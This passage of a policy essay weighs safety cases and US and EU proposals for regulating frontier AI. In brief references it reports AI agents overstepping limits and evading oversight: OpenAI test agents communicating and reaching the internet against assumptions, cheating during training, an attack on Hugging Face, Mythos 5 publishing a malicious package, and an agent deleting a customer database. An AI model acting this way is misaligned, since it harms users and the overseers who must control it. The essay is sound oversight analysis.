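A safety case is supposed to connect all this evidence to a decision. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) limit the safety case's claim to deployment in a given context, so any difference between the test conditions and that context could make the argument fail. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of such an argument a defeater, and a useful safety case lists the likely defeaters in advance.

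For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it can't permanently destroy a customer's data. The developer could support this with evidence that the agent can't delete anything without a person's confirmation, that it can't reach the backups, and that staff reject dangerous requests. The first point would fail if the logs showed a single unconfirmed deletion, the second if the agent connected to the backups, and the third if staff approved more than 5% of planted requests. The safety case should also name the person who must stop the expansion if any of these points fails.

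A list like this could have changed what happened at OpenAI, which assumed that the agents in its tests could not communicate with each other or use the internet. If a safety case had listed either behavior as a defeater, the team that saw both in late May would have had a written reason to stop the tests. Instead, the people who responded to the outage in July did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen.

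*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes training among the decisions that developers should be able to justify with a safety case. That seems right after the Hugging Face attack, because a safety case at the release stage would have come too late. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to it.

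OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. It introduced a compulsory test of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before wider use inside the company. In August it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. During such a pause, a regulator could require a written safety case stating which results would allow training to continue and which would stop it.

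The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers have to think of the right defeaters. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it probably would not have listed that situation as a defeater. The developer also has an incentive to name defeaters that are unlikely to occur. An independent reviewer should add some, and the case should make any serious surprise a reason to pause, even one nobody listed.

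### Questions for a demonstration report

A reviewer can ask the questions below about any report of an AI demonstration. If an answer is missing, the regulator should allow less exposure in the next stage but need not refuse approval.

| Question | Reason to worry |
|---|---|
| Which model version, harness, instructions and permissions did the testers use, and what will customers get? | The report gives only a product name |
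| How often did the model's reasoning mention a test, and did it act differently in those runs? | Nobody looked, or the report gives only the overall rate |
| What happens with the best tools and the fewest safeguards that a user could have? | The developer tried one setup |
| How did the testers score rule-breaking, and when did they decide? | There is one total, or the rule changed after the results came in |
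| How many independent tasks does the failure rate come from? | The report counts repeated runs of a few tasks |
| Which tasks were impossible or broken, and what did the system do with them? | The testers dropped them without explanation |
| What could the system reach during the test, and who checked? | The only barrier was an instruction to the model |
| Which monitors were running, and could the person on call stop the test? | The evidence comes only from replays of known incidents |
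| What could the developer withhold or remove from the outside testers' report? | The testers can't disclose the terms |
| What has changed since the test? | The developer describes the changes as minor but has not repeated any tests |
| What observation would show that the conclusion is wrong, and who would have to act on it? | The developer can't name one |

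## Which order AI laws and proposals follow

A reviewer can insist on answers to these questions only if she has the power to limit or refuse a release. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law giving any agency that power over frontier models. Several bills would do so, but any that fail to pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The European Union has an AI law but has postponed many of the law's requirements.

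None of these schemes appears to require a limited trial with real users before approval. Where testing comes first, it consists of evaluations by a government or hired testers, so such schemes are demonstration-first only in a loose sense.

### Testing first

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, is the clearest example of putting testing before standards. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results,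 including proposed standards and licensing requirements. It would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The ban requires developers to take part in testing, but it doesn't require their models to pass. A developer whose model did badly would receive a formal report on its risks and could then release it anyway. That suits the sponsors' aim of collecting evidence before Congress chooses a standard. But the bill doesn't specify whether a developer has taken part once it hands over the model, or only once the department finishes testing. If handing over the model is enough, the developer could release it before the department had tested it. If the department has to finish first, it could hold up a release indefinitely by working slowly.

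Testing first works best for dangers testers can provoke in a laboratory, such as help with hacking. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes serious harm to labour markets, which no test before release will reveal. Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to combine early testing with reports of what goes wrong later, and the bill has no standing system for such reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee in September 2025.

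President Trump chose a voluntary version in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public gets it. This early release to partners is closer to a limited trial than anything in the other schemes, but its purpose is to help defenders of critical infrastructure, not to collect evidence about the model.

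An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The order also rules out using its review scheme to create mandatory licences.

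The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework, and an official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories and the public could not see which models it covered. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. According to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the policy analyst Dean Ball bet that officials kept the framework secret to hide their failure to agree on any threshold better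 than 10²⁶ operations.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train its model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published the encryption strength or processor speed that triggers an export control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the order does little about biological weapons or loss of control.

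The Commerce Department's testing centre, long known as CAISI, could have supplied some public evidence. It made testing agreements with developers in May 2026 but has since stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The usual argument for testing first is that lawmakers can base a standard on the results, but this requires that lawmakers see them.

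In September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Each company can apparently write its own standards, which matters more than this gap.

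### Power to stop, with no published requirement

Within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to take two models off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, days after their launch, as TechCentral recounts. Congress had designed those controls mainly for physical goods. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

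Anthropic replied that rivals' less capable models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, by De Mooy's count. Anthropic said the negotiation to end it had no rules, protocol or playbook.

Lutnick may have been right to worry. A model that writes attack code for anyone who asks is dangerous, and suspending a hosted model is reversible. But no published rule specified how much hacking help was too much, or whether it mattered that other models offered the same help. If Anthropic was right that its rivals' models did, the suspension interrupted thousands of legitimate users and did little to hinder attackers. Outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's claim.

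The FAA also acted overnight when it grounded the Boeing 787, but it had published its battery requirement years earlier. Boeing therefore knew which requirement its aircraft had failed and roughly what a fix had to achieve, whereas Anthropic had to find this out by negotiating.

Secrecy hurts the government too. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so people could easily suspect that the suspension was a punishment. With a published requirement, Lutnick could have shown that he would have treated any company the same way. TechCentral reports that after the shutdown, the R Street Institute called the export order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

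### A test method first and a mandate later

About a month later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before entering the US market. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan.

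This order makes sense when regulators know which risk concerns them but can't yet measure it well. Companies don't have to pass the test while it is still unreliable, and they can prepare for the mandate. The order suits hacking and some kinds of deception, because testers can build exercises for these and improve them. It works less well when a model does damage before release, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

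Hassabis doesn't explain how anyone would decide that the tests were robust, and the IMO's plan for autonomous ships has the same gap. The companies that pay for the body would also gain from postponing the mandate. The body could reduce that problem by committing in advance to test its own method on models with known faults.

The plan would also leave the US government's export powers in place. Under the plan, Anthropic would have had a published test to pass before launch and an agreed procedure for fixing flaws afterwards, but Lutnick could still have acted as he did. Hassabis also doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. If they published the weights elsewhere, a ban on selling the model in the United States would achieve little.

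### Standards first, and who waits when they are late

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, and requires the systems behind them to be suitably accurate and robust and to allow human oversight. It leaves the measurable details mostly to technical standards, which the European Commission asked standards bodies to finish by April 2025. They missed that date by a wide margin. These requirements were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI inside products such as machinery, but the EU has moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

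Late standards were a real reason for the postponement. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the duties once the standards were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. The final law kept only fixed dates. But the delay wasn't legally necessary, since following the standards is voluntary. The duties could have applied on time, and each company would have had to work out its own way to prove compliance. Companies and several governments had also been campaigning to slow the act down because of cost and competition, and their best argument was that the standards were missing.

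The EU had thus set a binding duty without a settled way to check it, which is only half of a technical requirement. The act suits harms that people already understand, such as discrimination in hiring. It largely misses ordinary coding agents, because deleting a company's database isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Its separate duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, are more about the developer's own assessments and safeguards than about what a particular agent does.

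The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead make developers wait for the safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written the rules. During this pause, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The ban on superintelligence would be separate from the pause. People who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

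This order is right if one believes the next training run could produce a system nobody can control, because no trial would be small enough to be safe. The weakness is the condition for ending the pause, because a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured AI could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. Read literally, a ban on modifying systems would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. The pause can't be enforced on weights that people have already downloaded.

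The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would set a much narrower standard by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For the risk of loss of control, a regulator should settle the shutdown mechanism before running trials.

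But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. It also excludes any system offered to others unless the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system could therefore be exempt in its first year, when people know least about how it behaves.

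### Frameworks, audits and an emergency brake

Most of the remaining proposals combine the two orders. In these proposals, developers write their own safety frameworks, somebody checks them, and the government can intervene in an emergency.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*).

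The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), such an order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would have made the June suspension harder, though an official could still have claimed a different ground.

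Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, uses similar figures. It covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, which would have prevented what happened to it in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

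Court review protects well against arbitrary orders, but it is slow to stop an agent that is already out of control. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems within about an hour. No court would have ruled in that time, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Both bills therefore leave the early stages of an incident to the developer.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a compromise on speed in which an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The blueprint would also cover models that developers use only internally, including the systems that attacked Hugging Face.

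ARI's main contribution is a cycle for setting standards. Developers first file safety frameworks, and government examiners check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. The regulator uses their findings and outside research to set minimum standards, and repeats this process periodically. Private auditors could later take over much of the checking, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate. This matters because an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework will pass a developer whose framework requires very little.

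ARI would let the regulator relax a technical rule after an advance in safety research, but never in a way that reduced the safety margin. The history of reactor cooling is a reason to doubt this restriction. After the LOFT tests revealed a wide margin, the nuclear regulator let utilities use some of it, which ARI's restriction would arguably have forbidden. The restriction could even weaken the first standards, because a regulator that knows it can never lower its standards may prefer to set low ones at the start.

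The weakest part of these proposals is how they define their terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of a plan for federal rules, objected that "severe risk" had no definition, although several duties depended on it, and that loss of control had no agreed test. Other bodies are now supplying some definitions. In October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. Congress could use that definition for incident reports long before anyone can define catastrophe.

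Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would examine each covered model before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports.

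American drug law had a similar default before 1962, and Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market only by repeatedly restarting the review period. De Mooy nevertheless wants release to be the default, because otherwise officials can block a model by doing nothing. She would require the government to cite a specific legal power to keep a restriction. That rule is fair for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it if the late review finds a problem. Open weights should stay unreleased by default, because the developer could not withdraw them if the review found a problem on day 61.

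California's 2025 AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with a bill that adds outside auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares such state laws with the June draft that would have restricted the states for three years and later became the FRONTIER Act.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. AVERI, a research institute that praised the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Order matters here too, because if a federal law cancelled existing rules immediately and issued new ones two years later, it would create an unintended gap.

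Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, the full text was still unavailable. The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

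The mixed schemes fit rare, large-scale misuse, where an audit can check the safeguards and an emergency order can interrupt the harm. They mostly do not cover ordinary malfunctions. They place duties on companies that train the largest models, so Anthropic would have had duties in the PocketOS case, while Cursor, which built the agent, would probably have had none.

| Scheme | What comes first | Who judges | What can the government block? | Status in December 2026 |
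|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory tests, then a plan for standards | Energy Department, with no pass mark | Release by a developer that doesn't take part | In Senate committee |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review of hacking ability | NSA director decides which models count | Nothing under the order itself | In force; framework unpublished as of October |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary tests | The Commerce Department's centre | Nothing | In place since May; centre has stopped publishing |
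| White House accord | Auditors, then companies' own standards | Company boards and hired auditors | Nothing | First deadline 31 December |
| Hassabis's standards body | A test method, then a mandate | Industry-funded body with a mostly independent board | Nothing at first; later, entry to the US market | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | General requirements, then technical standards | Mostly the company; authorities check later | Sale or use of systems that break the rules | Law; duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
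| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A halt until rules exist | New federal department | Training, changes and new releases | In committee in both houses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A shutdown requirement | Homeland Security | Operation after an incident | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' frameworks, then audits | Auditors; Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee; new version not yet published |
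| American AI Security Act | Regulations, then review of each model | NSA | Release, unless the review is late | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers' tests, then outside evaluation | Evaluators, Commerce and a judge | Release or use, if the risk is imminent | Unpublished draft |
| ARI blueprint | Frameworks, then a cycle of rising standards | Government examiners; courts in emergencies | Development, internal use and release | Proposal |
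| California and Illinois laws | Developers' frameworks | State officials; in Illinois also auditors | Nothing in advance | California's in force; Illinois lawmakers passed theirs in 2026 |

### The dispute over licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out the standard case against licensing in R Street's 2023 paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, regulators need expertise in its uses, which existing agencies already have. The people who regulate medical devices, for example, know more about medical AI than a new AI agency would. They also expected large companies to help write the rules and then benefit from costs that smaller rivals couldn't bear. They added that because developers update their products weekly or even daily, many audits would be out of date before they were finished.

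The argument about updates still looks strong, and it applies to any licence for a fixed version of an AI agent. The argument about existing agencies now looks weaker. OpenAI's agents were not part of any medical, financial or transport product when they broke into Hugging Face, so an agency responsible for one such use would have had no reason to inspect them beforehand.

Thierer and Chilson were also right that big companies would get an advantage, but they expected licensing to create it, and it has appeared without licensing. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers could read the government's framework in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

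Other critics consider voluntary review too weak. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that international bodies for banking and money laundering worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Voluntary compliance, he said, produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", according to TechCentral. Gottheimer thinks outside testing companies can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

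Other critics complain that the same voluntary review is compulsory in practice. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion. Both complaints can be true, because some companies are under more pressure than others. A company that wants government contracts, or that remembers what happened in June, will submit its models, while a foreign developer that publishes weights can ignore the review. The review therefore puts the most pressure on the companies most willing to cooperate, which is a poor way to choose whom to regulate.

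For hacking and biological weapons, a narrow legal requirement with a public threshold, a deadline and an appeal looks better than the present arrangement, even by the standards of people who dislike licensing. A small company could at least find out whether the rule covered it. For most other uses of AI, Thierer and Chilson make the stronger argument, and agencies that already know the field should deal with the faults.

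Their best reply would be that narrow licensing rules usually widen over time. As computing gets cheaper, a limit of 10²⁶ operations will cover more companies, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any new definition, which would stop officials from widening the scope on their own but would also make it slow to release companies that should no longer be covered. ARI would let the regulator adjust the limit on a fixed schedule, which is quicker but gives officials more discretion. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the regulator raise the limit on its own but requiring congressional approval to lower it.
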